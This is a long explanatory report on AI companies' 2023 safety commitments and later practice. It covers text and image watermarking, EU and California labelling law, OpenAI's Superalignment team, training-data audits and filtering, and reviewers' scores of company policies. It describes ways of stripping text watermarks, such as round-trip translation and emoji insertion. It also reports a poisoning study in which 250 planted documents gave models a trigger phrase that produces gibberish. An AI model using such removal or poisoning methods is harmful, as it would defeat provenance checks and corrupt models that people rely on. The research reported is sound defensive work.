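Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts because there are fewer words to count. With the same 65% share of green words, a 20-word message has 13 green words, compared with the ten expected by chance. Its z is 1.3, and about one human message in eight would score at least as high. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. If someone replaces half of the 200 words without knowing which words are green, the expected green count falls from 130 to 115 and z falls to 2.1. About one human text in 50 would score at least that high. A complete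 rewrite brings z back to around zero.

The generator must also have several sensible words to choose from. After "2+2=" there is only one sensible continuation, whether or not it is green. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that most computer code leaves plenty of choice, for instance in the names of variables.

Favouring green words changes the model's writing slightly. Aaronson devised a method at OpenAI in 2022 that avoids this. The generator uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate word a random-looking number *r* between 0 and 1. It then calculates r^(1/p) for each word, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word, and picks the word with the highest result. Say the model gives "happy" a probability of 0.7 and "glad" 0.3, and their values of *r* are 0.4 and 0.9. The results are 0.27 and 0.70, so the generator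 writes "glad". Over many choices with different values of *r*, it still picks "happy" 70% of the time.

The detector can recalculate *r* for each word without seeing the user's prompt. It adds up the words' scores, −ln(1 − r), which average 1 in human writing and more in watermarked text. Here "glad" scores 2.3, while "happy" would have scored 0.5.

When Anthropic introduced a watermark in 2026, the technology blogger John Gruber objected that a detectable signal must make the writing worse. Aaronson replied that the model was already choosing at random among many equally good versions, and that the watermark only changes the source of the randomness. He is right about his own kind of method, but Gruber's objection is partly valid for methods that favour green words.

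No method of this kind stops a determined user. Aaronson lists several ways to remove the mark, such as translating the text into French and back, or asking the model to put an emoji between the words and then deleting the emojis. He also cites a proof that, under plausible assumptions, no text watermark can be foolproof. The British government accepted this in 2023 and hoped only to add some cost and inconvenience to deception. That is a reasonable aim, since many people who pass off AI writing as their own won't take the trouble to remove a watermark.

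### What the companies wrote in 2023

Google DeepMind reported the most progress. In August 2023 it launched a trial version of SynthID, which put an invisible watermark into images that Google Cloud customers made with its Imagen model. It admitted that SynthID was not foolproof against extreme changes to an image. It was also working on metadata and hashes, and said it was building watermarking into its generative models from the start.

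Microsoft explained signed metadata well and had a definite plan to add it to images from Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator. It was also exploring fingerprinting, which recognises a known image from its features, as a backup.

Meta put a visible watermark on pictures from its Meta AI assistant and was developing a way to record their origin inside the file. A visible mark helps people who have no detector, but anyone can crop it out. Meta did not mention text from Llama 2, which would have been especially hard to mark because the methods above work in the software that picks the words, and someone who runs a downloaded model can use different software.

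Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material* notes that Claude produced only text and that no industry standard existed for labelling it. Anthropic called watermarking "possibly intractable" for short passages and wanted governments, companies and researchers to agree on standards first. Its main safeguard was a rule against passing off Claude's answers as human writing. Anthropic was right about short passages, but the rule gave readers no way to tell whether anyone had broken it.

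OpenAI promised to develop labels for "audiovisual content" and deploy them broadly across its new frontier systems. It was internally testing a classifier for DALL-E 3 images. It promised nothing for text, although its best-known product, ChatGPT, generated text.

### The watermark that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had built a text watermark. Aaronson writes that his colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested the method, and that OpenAI's leaders decided against using it mainly because they feared customers would move to a competitor without one. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year. If so, OpenAI had it by about the time it answered the British government. The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which summarizes that report, says the company was divided and that some users had said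 they would use ChatGPT less.

OpenAI gave reporters other reasons, saying that bad actors could get around the watermark and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers, according to BTW Media. The second concern is serious because someone who writes in a second language may use ChatGPT only to correct their grammar, and a watermark would make this look the same as having it write the whole essay. But OpenAI could have partly addressed this by explaining what a match means. The commercial worry was harder for one company to solve alone, but a rule that applied to every company would have removed most of it.

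### Text watermarks in use

Google went ahead without such a rule. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the text version of its SynthID watermark. The model draws several candidate words according to their usual probabilities. The candidates are then paired off in a knockout tournament, with a secret key determining the winner of each round, and the model writes the final winner. The researchers compared nearly 20 million watermarked and ordinary answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't annoy people, but the comparison didn't measure how well it survives attempts to remove it.

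Google uses the watermark in Gemini and has published code for it, but restricted who could use its detector. Aaronson complains that this made it of limited use to academics who wanted to catch students cheating. Most readers get no benefit from the watermark if only a few people can use the detector, but if anyone can use the detector, a student who is cheating can keep editing an essay until it passes.

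Anthropic adopted a watermarking method based on SynthID-Text in August 2026. It applies the watermark worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and has extended it to many older models. The watermark may be unreliable on some of those older models if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Detection is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and Anthropic plans to widen access.

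OpenAI changed its position on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. But the company planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the European Union within weeks, and to let software developers elsewhere opt in. Its detector is available to researchers first.

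OpenAI's own figures support its caution. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written ones. Changing a quarter of the words reduced that to 17%. A 1% error rate is also far too high for accusing students, since a university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100.

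One possible reason for the steep fall from 80% to 17% is that changing a word can also spoil the scores of nearby words. If each score depends on a word and the four before it, changing a quarter of the words at random leaves only about 24% of the scores intact.

Another reason is the design of OpenAI's method, called textGrain. In Aaronson's original method the key settles every choice, so the same prompt can produce the same answer each time. OpenAI wanted to keep some variety, so textGrain limits how much the key can influence each word. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out how this limit affects detection. They considered a text of *n* words in which a share n^(−p) still carries the watermark after editing and the model's uncertainty about each next word is about n^(−q). For very long texts, the basic version of textGrain can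 be detected only if p + q is below 1/2, while for Aaronson's method it is enough that 2p + q is below 1.

For example, let p be 0.2 and q be 0.4. In a text of 10,000 words, about 16% of the words would still carry the mark, and the model would typically have been about 97% sure of each next word. The sum for textGrain is 0.6, too high for detection, while the sum for Aaronson's method is 0.8, which is low enough. These limits describe what happens as texts grow ever longer and don't predict the result for a particular essay. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also built a simple method that keeps as much randomness as textGrain and can still be detected in some cases where textGrain can't. The loss therefore comes from OpenAI's design, and a better one might avoid it.

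### Labels on images and sound

Companies have made more progress with pictures. Amazon launched an image generator in November 2023 that put an invisible watermark in every picture by default. OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL-E 3 images in 2024 and later to videos from its Sora model. InfoQ (2026) lists Meta as another company that uses C2PA.

A signature in a file's metadata helps viewers only if it reaches them. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can all remove or break the metadata. OpenAI therefore added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. Metadata can hold detailed information about a file, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI also opened a public tool that checks for both. The tool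 does not report a picture as genuine when it finds neither.

A detector is much more useful when it covers several companies rather than one, so it is encouraging that OpenAI adopted a competitor's watermark. Google's other SynthID partners include Apple, ElevenLabs and NVIDIA, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

Social media platforms have done poorly in tests of whether they label AI-generated material. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its C2PA metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated test posts. Both tests came before OpenAI added SynthID to its images, but watermarks, like metadata,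 help viewers only if platforms check for them and show the result.

### The law in Europe and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a way that machines can detect. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound but exempts text. Aaronson finds the reasons for this exemption hard to understand.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's AI Transparency Act |
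|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, postponed from 1 January |
| What the developer must do | Mark output so that machines can detect it, as far as technically feasible | Put a hidden label in the content, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool |
| Who else has duties | Those who publish deepfakes or certain texts on matters of public interest | Large online platforms from 2027 and makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028 |
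| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 for each violation, with each day counted separately |

The later European date gave companies time to add marks to existing products. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) links Anthropic's watermark directly to Article 50, and OpenAI also cites Article 50 as the reason for its own watermark. A legal duty on all providers got companies to watermark their text when the voluntary promises of 2023 had not, probably because no company had to fear losing customers to a competitor that left its text unmarked.

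The words "technically feasible" leave room for argument about how good a watermark must be. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The code gives companies one way to show that they comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Amazon or Inflection (European Commission, 2026). Amazon and Inflection must still obey the act where it applies to their products.

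United Nations University notes that the code exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking. That is about 150 English words. A limit makes sense because a green-list watermark is harder to detect reliably in short text. But this limit exempts most social media posts and many product reviews, where one person could use AI to pose as hundreds of authors.

The duty to tell readers about AI-written text is narrower still. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says it generally applies only to published text that informs the public on matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print a carefully edited AI-written article without saying so, though the text may carry a watermark.

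California's next step addresses the weakness found in the platform tests. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check uploads for standard provenance data and show it to users. They must also not knowingly remove it, as far as technically feasible.

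## Safety research and checks on training data

Two areas of the government guide cover safety research and checks on training data. They probably contain the easiest and the hardest of the 42 practices to meet. In a 2023 review, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues judged that all six companies they examined conducted research to advance AI safety, but that none met the practice of letting outsiders examine training data.

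A company can publish a paper on bias without revealing much, but disclosing its training data may expose trade secrets or show that it copied books it never paid for.

### The research pledges

The UK Government listed ten subjects for research, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment (getting a model to do what its designers intend), privacy and crime. A company could arguably meet this practice with one paper on any of them. The other three practices are harder to meet. Companies should build tools against likely harms, and might need to delay a release until the tools are ready. They should help outsiders study effects on society, such as unemployment, without excluding researchers they expect to be critical. They should publish their results unless that would be dangerous.

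So8res raised a different objection, that the phrase "identify and address the emerging risks" assumes companies can fix problems as they appear. He thought present methods of building AI would probably never be safe for systems much smarter than people. He wanted the government to ask for alignment research instead, because that wording left more room to conclude that a whole approach should be abandoned.

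Six of the companies offered the following:

| Company | Pledge or figure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $20 million over three years, shared with the US National Science Foundation | Fairness in AI, from 2019 |
| Google DeepMind | A $20 million Google fund for think tanks and universities | Responsible AI, including its effects on security and jobs |
| Inflection | Research due as the company entered 2024, no amount given | The psychology of AI companions |
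| Meta | Two programmes, no amounts given | Trials of AI policies; a community of academic researchers |
| Microsoft | 125 projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries | Alignment, but also useful applications and scientific discovery |
| OpenAI | 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023; $1 million in grants | Aligning superintelligence; AI for cybersecurity |

The numbers are easy to compare but are a poor measure of safety. Amazon's fairness programme was productive, with 283 reported publications, but fairness research is unlikely to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. Microsoft did not say how many of its 125 projects concerned alignment. Google's $20 million fund equalled about 37 minutes of its parent company's 2022 revenue. Google DeepMind also had several teams working full-time on ethics, safety and governance. These teams probably mattered more than the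 fund, but the company did not say how many people were in them.

Inflection also called for an international panel on AI safety, modelled on the one that assesses climate science. Governments at the summit commissioned something similar, a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Anthropic described safety research as an important part of its mission. In the same week as its letter to the government, it published an interpretability experiment. Its researchers took a tiny language model with 512 neurons in the layer they studied and separated the neurons' activity into more than 4,000 patterns, many of which matched a recognisable subject such as legal text or DNA sequences. The following year they extended the method to one of Anthropic's commercial models. Other researchers can check published work like this, which makes it better evidence than a pledge.

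### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made the boldest promise. Companies usually align a model by having people judge its answers, and OpenAI wrote that this would fail once models became much smarter than those people. It aimed to solve the problem within four years, by July 2027. A new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use a lot of computing power to scale up its work.

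Matthew Gray, writing in So8res's post, called OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher "wildly unrealistic" but praised the company for making a prediction that could turn out to be false. The plan is also circular, because someone must first make sure that the automated researcher is trustworthy.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on supervision. Nobody can yet test how humans would supervise a superintelligence, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. They also used a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when the weak model disagreed. On language tasks, the resulting model performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was much better than the weak model but below GPT-4's usual level. The team also offered $10 million in grants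 for outside research, partly funded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by June 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units by that date and 500 a year later, the team's 20 units would be only 4% of the new total. OpenAI also said it would provide the computing power over four years but gave no schedule, so it could give the team very little at first and still meet the pledge.

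The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Palazzolo reported in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike complained the team had too few resources and too little say over the company's work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked Leike for his contributions. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research.

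A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never got the computing power it was promised, according to people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips, and the team's share never came close to 20%.

A later investigation by The New Yorker put the share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. This is a brief second-hand summary, and the figure's significance depends heavily on which total it refers to. In the example above, 2% of the June 2023 total would be 2 units, a tenth of the promise, while 2% of the later total would be 10 units, which is respectable for the first year of four. The refused requests are therefore stronger evidence against OpenAI than the percentage.

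On the day of Kahn's report, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update that mentioned neither the team nor the 20%. The company wrote that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and that investment in it would only increase. That summer, it told US senators, in reply to their questions, that the 20% had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team. This is hard to reconcile with its statement to the British government, which promised the computing power to "this effort" in a passage about Superalignment.

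The broader reading also makes the pledge almost impossible to check. In the same update, OpenAI said its models had become safer partly because they were smarter. If building a smarter model counts as safety work, OpenAI could count most of its computing power towards the 20%.

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers as well as the team. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had built the company's unused text watermark. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that April, estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had gone. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, so some of this research probably continued there.

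Later pledges have mostly been about money. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, a research fund run by UK AISI, had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were already backers. In October 2025 the nonprofit that controls OpenAI announced $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", but did not say how it would divide the money between them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that outside reviewers credited companies for research on interpretability and on monitoring models' reasoning, but found existential safety to be the industry's weakest area.

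### What the government wanted companies to do with data

The UK government hoped that data checks would help companies find and remove material likely to make their models dangerous. Its guide advises companies, before they collect any data, to make sure they have the right to use it and to consider whether they could manage with less.

The company then audits the data before training. The audit should cover small fine-tuning datasets as well as the huge ones, because the small ones have a disproportionate effect on the model's behaviour. The company looks for private information, bias, misinformation, abusive material and anything that could give a model dangerous abilities. It may need outside experts, since most people wouldn't recognise which biology papers would help someone make a weapon. The government also wanted companies to audit the data that customers use to fine-tune models.

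If an audit finds a problem, the company can remove the material, add data to correct an imbalance, or use harmful examples to teach the model to refuse. The company should also use the results in its risk assessment before training, when there is not yet a model to test.

Finally, independent auditors should examine the data. To protect secrets, the company could give them an artificial dataset with the sensitive parts removed, or let them query the real one under privacy controls. The artificial dataset would be much less useful, because it would leave out things auditors need to find, such as pirated books and home addresses.

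The government acknowledged that a model may work out information its developer removed. So8res thought data controls were fine but minor, and doubted they would matter for long.

### What the companies wrote about data

OpenAI named three sources of training data: the public internet, licensed data, and material from users and its own human trainers. The vast majority came from the internet. The company removed hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly collect personal information. Website owners could block its crawler, GPTBot, and artists could fill in a form to keep their images out of future image models. These options are useful, but OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot only in August 2023, months after it had released GPT-4.

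Google DeepMind had the best internal procedure. A team that wanted to use a dataset sent a request to a dedicated data team, which started a review of the dataset's origins, content and licence. Research, ethics, security, commercial and legal staff contributed, and the company could alter the data before approving it. The data team then controlled access to it. The reviewers kept records that an outside auditor could have used, but Google DeepMind did not offer to show them to one.

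Inflection's lawyers and chief executive jointly reviewed all its training data. This put responsibility at the top of the company, but they were not obvious choices for spotting dangerous biological information. Meta put every Llama 2 dataset through a privacy review and excluded its own users' data, but it trained the models behind other products on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Microsoft wrote mainly about protecting customers' data. It also promised to defend commercial customers against copyright lawsuits over the output of its Copilot assistants, which determines who pays if the training data causes a problem but doesn't help find the problem.

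Amazon reviewed the data for its Titan models for bias, toxicity, legal problems and quality. Two of its other promises conflict with the government's guide. It deleted data it no longer needed between rounds of training, which protects privacy but leaves less for a later auditor to examine. It also promised that customers' fine-tuning data would stay completely private, although the government wanted developers to audit such data. Complete privacy would probably appeal both to business customers and to people who fine-tune models for criminal purposes.

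None of these six companies mentioned removing information about weapons in its answer on data, but the government's question had not mentioned it either.

Anthropic described no audits of its training data. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought this was because it had misread the question as being about user data only. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its approach to user data, telling Claude users that they had until 28 September to decide whether it could train on their conversations. Before that, according to The American Bazaar, it had not trained on consumer chats and had normally deleted them within 30 days.

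Anthropic now describes this data as coming from users who have "opted into" training. But Business Today (2025) reported that existing users saw a large "Accept" button above a much smaller switch, which was already on. A user who pressed the button without noticing the switch therefore counted as having opted in.

### What outsiders have found in training data

Outside audits of training data can find serious problems. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion images that developers had used to train image generators. It identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse, and LAION, the nonprofit that published the list, took it offline. The researchers could do this only because the list was public, so nobody outside the seven companies could run the same check on their private datasets.

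Outsiders have seen inside those datasets mostly through lawsuits. In 2024 OpenAI let lawyers for The New York Times search its training data on computers it controlled. The lawyers said they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their work. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but without the names and folders that made them useful, so an independent auditor would need better arrangements.

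The lawsuits also showed that "publicly available" is a vague description of training data. Court documents released in January 2025 showed that Meta had used LibGen, an online library of pirated books, for its Llama models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors. Judges in both cases found that training on books could be lawful, but the judge in Anthropic's case did not excuse the company for keeping pirated copies. The size of the settlement gives AI companies' lawyers a strong reason to keep auditors away from training data.

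### Experiments with filtering

In 2023 the government could only suggest that removing dangerous material from training data might help. Researchers have since tested this by training models from scratch with and without that material.

The most thorough test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, UK AISI and other organisations. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. To filter the data, they used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents that might help with biological weapons, then a classifier to check them more closely. This took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

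The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a model with access to a search engine might find what its developer had removed.

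Anthropic got a more modest result the same month. It used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, and trained new models on what was left. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic called this a 33% reduction because the models' advantage over guessing, which would score 25%, fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. That calculation is fair, but the original model was only slightly better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

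In January 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested filtering on models of different sizes and found that it worked better as the models grew. They used medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge, and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This is encouraging, although leading models are far larger. Filtering also has a drawback, because much of the biology that could help an attacker is useful to doctors.

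Removing harmful material from training data can also backfire. Meta's paper on Llama 2 said the company had deliberately left toxic text in the data, partly so that the model could be used to detect hate speech. A 2025 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues gave some support to this approach. They trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, and found that a moderate amount of 4chan text made the models easier to steer away from toxic answers afterwards. The same may not be true of information about weapons, because a model can refuse to help build a weapon without knowing how, whereas it has to recognise an insult to avoid it.

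Filters must also be extremely thorough to stop deliberate sabotage. In October 2025 Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. About the same number of documents worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. For the larger model, the planted text was 0.00016% of the training data, so an auditor who checked a random sample would almost certainly miss it.

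### What companies now disclose

OpenAI now lists more filters than it did in 2023. It reported removing material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from GPT-4o's training data, and reused those filters for the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Google mentions safety filters in its recent model cards, and Meta said it filtered data for Llama 4, but neither company gives enough detail to show how much dangerous material it removed. Anthropic lists its sources, which include public websites, "physical texts" and datasets from other businesses, and says its crawler does not copy websites whose operators have opted out.

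The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each general-purpose AI model. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the main public datasets, state whether they used licensed, user or AI-generated data, and list the websites they used most. Large companies list the top 10% of the domains they copied from, measured by the amount of content. A newspaper can use this list to see whether a developer relied heavily on its site, which it could previously learn only by suing.

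The summary is much less useful for judging safety. Companies report the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Llama 2's two trillion tokens would fall in the same band as a dataset a thousandth of the size. Companies must also describe how they remove illegal content, but most of the science that could help someone make a biological weapon is legal to publish. A developer could therefore complete the template without saying whether it had filtered out any of that science.

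## How reviewers scored the documents in 2023

Outside reviewers were already grading the companies' policies when the summit opened. The most systematic review came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. Its reviewers, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices in the government guide. They scored Anthropic highest, at 82%, and Meta lowest, at 48%.

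Other reviewers mostly agreed about the top and bottom of the list but not about the middle. The percentages look more exact than they are. A high percentage meant that a company had written something suitable about most of the practices, not that its policy was good or that the company followed it.

### The Leverhulme review

Fifteen people scored the policies, including specialists in AI regulation, forecasting, alignment and the security of language models. A company got two points for each practice its policy met, one point if the policy "maybe" met it, and none if it didn't. The maximum score, for meeting all 42 practices, was 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked each of the 252 scores. The reviewers borrowed from formal methods of expert judgement, in which people give their own answers and also discuss them.

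The reviewers had their results available within five days of the official release, before the summit began. They did not score Inflection, probably because its response arrived late. They did not report in their article how often the scorers disagreed, so it is hard for readers to judge a difference of a few points.

| Company | Score | Grade | What the reviewers praised | Where it mainly lost points |
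|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | The only published policy on scaling | Data, where it wrote only about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | A dedicated team that handles requests to use data | Scaling, where it was still preparing a policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Security | Scaling, where it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Safety research | Scaling, where its policy was unfinished |
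| Amazon | 58% | E | Physical security of its data centres | Reporting, including nothing on model cards or outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | F | Safety research | Security and misuse |

The reviewers could not tell whether OpenAI's upcoming policy would set risk thresholds in advance, attach precautions to each one or prepare for a pause. They called Microsoft's security controls "excellent" but wanted the company to require more than one person to authorise access to model weights.

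The reviewers connected Meta's low score with its decision to release weights, which limits what it can do about misuse. But the government had noted that a developer that releases weights can still take some steps, such as trying to enforce its licence, so Meta could have scored higher without changing its policy on open weights.

All six companies met the practice of conducting safety research. None met the practice of letting outsiders examine training data or that of preparing to withdraw a model quickly after severe misuse, and none did particularly well at sharing information with governments. These shared failures are probably the review's most useful result, because they identify specific gaps and don't depend on how anyone adds up the points.

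The companies' shared success in safety research is less informative. The reviewers suspected that the government had described this practice too broadly. A reader commenting on a later review by Zvi Mowshowitz thought the scores were inflated because every company got full marks for safety research, even though, in the reader's view, some were more than 100 times better at it than others.

### What the percentages hide

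Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues correctly concluded that no company was "meeting more than 82% of best practices", but 82% is Anthropic's share of the points, not the share of practices it met. If every score was a whole number, Anthropic had 69 points. It could have reached that total by fully meeting 34 practices and maybe meeting one more, or by fully meeting 27 and maybe meeting the other 15, so it fully met between 64% and 81% of the practices.

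A company that "maybe" met every practice, and clearly met none of them, would have scored 50%, two percentage points more than Meta.

The scores in the middle of the table were very close, with Google DeepMind and Microsoft on 63 points each and OpenAI on 62. OpenAI would have tied with the other two if the reviewers had given it a "maybe" instead of a "fails" on one practice. Anthropic would have received a C instead of a B if it had scored two points fewer. The reviewers published their spreadsheet, so anyone can enter different scores and see how the totals change.

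The weighting raises a bigger problem. Every practice counts equally, so an area that the government divided into many practices counts for more.

| Area | Practices | Points available | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 8 | 16 | 19% |
| Scaling | 7 | 14 | 17% |
| Misuse | 6 | 12 | 14% |
| Testing | 4 | 8 | 10% |
| Research | 4 | 8 | 10% |
| Data | 4 | 8 | 10% |
| Reporting | 3 | 6 | 7% |
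| Vulnerability reports | 3 | 6 | 7% |
| Labels for AI-generated material | 3 | 6 | 7% |

Security, scaling and misuse together account for half the points. A company would lose about 17 percentage points for failing every practice on scaling and seven for failing every practice on labels. These weights come from the way the government organised its guide, and nobody chose them to reflect the size of the risks. The result can still be defended, since a stolen model is probably more dangerous than an unlabelled picture.

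If each of the nine areas counted for 11% instead, a score of 75% could in principle fall anywhere from 62.5% to about 85%, depending on where the company lost points. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI would probably gain, because they lost points mainly in scaling, which would count for less. Anthropic might lose a little, because its weakest area was data, which would count for slightly more.

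Anthropic's first place may be due entirely to its score on scaling, which was worth 14 points. It finished six points ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If it beat either company by more than six points on scaling, that company scored higher than Anthropic across the other eight areas combined. This is quite likely for Microsoft, which had mostly deferred to OpenAI on scaling. Anthropic would still deserve its lead, because a rule for stopping is arguably the most important thing a company could have written, but the lead would reflect its strength in one area more than care across all nine.

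### Two readers who asked whether the policies were good

Nate Soares, writing as So8res, applied a much stricter test: whether the policies were adequate to the danger. He believes that any technical work towards AI smarter than humans carries an unacceptable risk. He found that none of the policies came close to adequate and would have given all six companies an F, though he added that some deserved "a much higher F grade than others".

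Soares had only skimmed the documents, and he filled the gaps with what he already knew about the companies. Matthew Gray, who read them more closely, contributed a second ranking to the same post. Neither ranked Inflection.

| Company | Leverhulme reviewers | Soares | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | Joint 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Joint 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | Joint 2 | 4 | 4 |
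| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The reviewers disagreed most about OpenAI. The Leverhulme reviewers took points off because it did not yet have a scaling policy. Soares placed OpenAI close behind Anthropic, which he preferred mainly because it seemed to take its level 4 models more seriously. Gray thought the two companies' documents were about equally good. He gave OpenAI credit for facing the alignment problem openly, even though he found its plan unrealistic.

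So OpenAI's ranking depends largely on how much credit companies should get for understanding a problem before they have a policy to deal with it.

One way to measure how far two rankings agree is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It uses the difference *d* between each company's two positions:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

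The Leverhulme reviewers' ranking of six companies has a rank correlation of about 0.81 with Soares's ranking and about 0.74 with Gray's. The Leverhulme reviewers' two joint second places count as 2.5 each. Compared with Soares's ranking, OpenAI differs by 2 places, Microsoft by 1.5 and Google DeepMind by 0.5, and the other three companies hold the same place in both. The squared differences add up to 6.5, which gives a correlation of 1 − 39/210.

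The correlation between the two rankings is 0.81, and only about one random order in 28 would agree with the Leverhulme ranking that well. But with only six companies, a small change in one score can shift the correlation noticeably. If OpenAI had received one more point from the Leverhulme reviewers, it would have tied with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and the correlation would have risen to 0.94. Most of the agreement comes from Anthropic at the top and Amazon and Meta at the bottom. Soares also knew the Leverhulme results when he published his own, so the two rankings were not completely independent.

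A rank correlation measures how closely reviewers agreed on the order of the companies, not how good they thought the policies were. One set of reviewers gave Anthropic a B and Soares gave it an F, but that difference doesn't affect the correlation. The correlation is decent evidence that Anthropic's policies were better than Meta's, but it doesn't show whether any of the policies were good enough.

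### Gray's case for Google DeepMind

In an earlier draft, Soares ranked Microsoft above Google DeepMind, which he thought was steering the discussion towards short-term worries about bias. Gray disagreed and judged Google DeepMind's answers as good as or better than Microsoft's in all nine areas.

As evidence, Gray quoted Google DeepMind's list of faults that outsiders might report, which includes misaligned or biased behaviour and a model that helps someone "assemble a bioweapon". He wrote that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks, nuclear risks or catastrophes. He concluded that Microsoft mainly wanted to keep its servers safe and obey the law, while Google DeepMind had realised that someone might use its product to kill people.

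Gray overstated this a little, because Microsoft's promise of outside testing did mention biological dangers. But he was right about the general difference.

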